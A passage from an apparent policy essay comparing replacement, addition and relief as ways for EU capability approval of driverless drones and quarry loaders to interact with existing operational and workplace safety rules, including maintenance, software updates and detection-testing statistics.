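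Maintenance causes a similar difficulty, because the authority approves a design and not the condition of a particular machine after two years of use. The 2022 regulation requires the operating manual to set out maintenance rules, and inspectors must be able to check the system during periodic roadworthiness tests. But the regulation binds the manufacturer, so unless another law requires the owner to follow the manual, a shuttle with a scratched sensor could keep running. If approval replaced the rules on each operation, maintenance duties would therefore have to stay in place, and relief from those rules could depend on up-to-date maintenance records.

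Software updates can change every machine of a type overnight. The 2022 regulation links the approval to an identified software version and requires the manufacturer to control its updates. If approval replaced the operational rules, none would remain to limit the damage from a faulty update. If approval were added to them, rules such as those that separate people from machines would still apply. Any relief from those rules could be suspended for the affected capability, so a loader with new braking software would go back behind a fence until its manufacturer had repeated the braking tests.

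The split of powers between the EU and its Member States is another reason to keep some operational rules. The 2022 regulation adds vehicle approval to those rules instead of replacing them. Subject to EU vehicle law, Member States can still regulate how driverless vehicles circulate and how they operate safely in traffic, and *Implementation of EU 2022/1426* notes that they also need to adapt their national rules. A national government could therefore respond to work-zone incursions through its traffic law, much as California did through its permit.

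Replacing operating rules with approval of the machine's capability would require Member States to give up their power to regulate operations on roads and in workplaces. This would be legally easier for drones, because the EU already regulates both their design and their operation. Exempting approved machines from some operating rules would let Member States keep those rules, but could produce 27 different lists of exemptions. The EU could reduce the differences by defining the tests once and letting each government decide which exemptions to grant machines that pass.

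Nawaz considers the commitment to human-centred technology to be at stake in drone oversight. That commitment could mean that a person must control every machine, or that machines must serve people and remain subject to human decisions. The second meaning seems better. If driverless cars injure far fewer people than cars with drivers, requiring a driver in each one would protect the driver's role but expose everyone else on the road to more injuries.

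The 2022 regulation has several safeguards of this kind that do not need a driver. Passengers can ask the vehicle to stop. In an unavoidable crash, the system may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or put the people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside. But people near a machine also have an interest in how a company uses it. Workers, for example, have a right to be consulted about new technology. Replacing operational rules with approval of the machine's capability would weaken that right if workplace rules were among those removed.

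Relief is the best of the three when there is good evidence of a specific capability. Without that evidence, addition is safer, though it makes companies satisfy two sets of rules. Perlo and colleagues, who favour mandatory testing and certification for robots, already found the overlap between the AI Act and machinery law confusing before the 2026 changes.

The main danger with relief, as with narrowing an overseer's role, is that it may remove benefits that nobody wrote down. An authority would have to look for these benefits before granting relief.

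### The three proposals applied to a drone and a loader

| Proposal | The bridge drone | The quarry loader |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Flies wherever its approved conditions are met, without a flight authorisation | Works on any site that meets its approved conditions, without separate site rules |
| Addition | Needs approval as well as an authorisation | Needs outside approval, and the employer keeps every duty |
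| Relief | The authority accepts its tested abilities but still examines the route | May work near people at low speed, but the employer still plans the routes |

EU law already offers drones limited relief of this kind, since those with certain class labels can fly standard scenarios on the basis of a declaration. To extend this relief, an authority could test once how well a drone model detects other aircraft, and the companies that fly it would no longer each have to prove that ability. Authorities in other Member States could rely on the same result.

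The evidence needed would depend on the risk. Under SORA, the drone on the bridge route should detect roughly half of the aircraft that come near. Five detections in five independent trials would show with 95 per cent confidence that it detects more than half, because a system that detected only half would detect all five aircraft just 3 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it detects 99.9 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a miss. The trials would also have to represent the local traffic. If gliders without transmitters fly near the bridge, the trials would have to include them, because a drone that detects only radio signals would miss them.

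The quarry company would still have to check the route for crowds and other local risks. Replacing the rules for each operation with capability approval would remove that check, while adding approval to those rules would make the company prove the drone's detection ability again even though an authority had already tested it.

Relaxing an employer's duties for the loader would need more preparation, because machinery has no general system of type-approval. Manufacturers can assess many driverless machines themselves, and it would be unwise to relax those duties on the basis of a manufacturer's own assessment. The Commission could bring in a notified body by using its power to amend the list of riskier machinery. It would also need a reporting system for machines already in use. The delegated acts due by August 2028 must provide for such a system only where the AI is high-risk, and the loader's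 AI may not be.

The Machinery Regulation already lets manufacturers choose, in some cases, devices that detect people instead of a fence. A capability rule could make that choice more precise. The loader in the earlier illustration stops by itself in about 2 metres at 10 kilometres per hour and in about 7 metres at 20 kilometres per hour. A notified body could approve it to share an area with workers at up to 10 kilometres per hour and require a fence at higher speeds.

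The same approach could clarify when the supervisory function is "relevant". A loader shown to stop safely and wait might not need the function in a fenced yard at night, but would still need it below an unstable rock face.

Adding capability approval to the existing operational duties would suit a new loader with little evidence behind it, but an employer would gain little from buying a better-tested model if every duty stayed the same. Replacing those duties with approval would be hard to justify on any quarry site. Even an excellent detector can't detect someone behind a parked trailer, so the employer would still have to move the trailer or the crossing.
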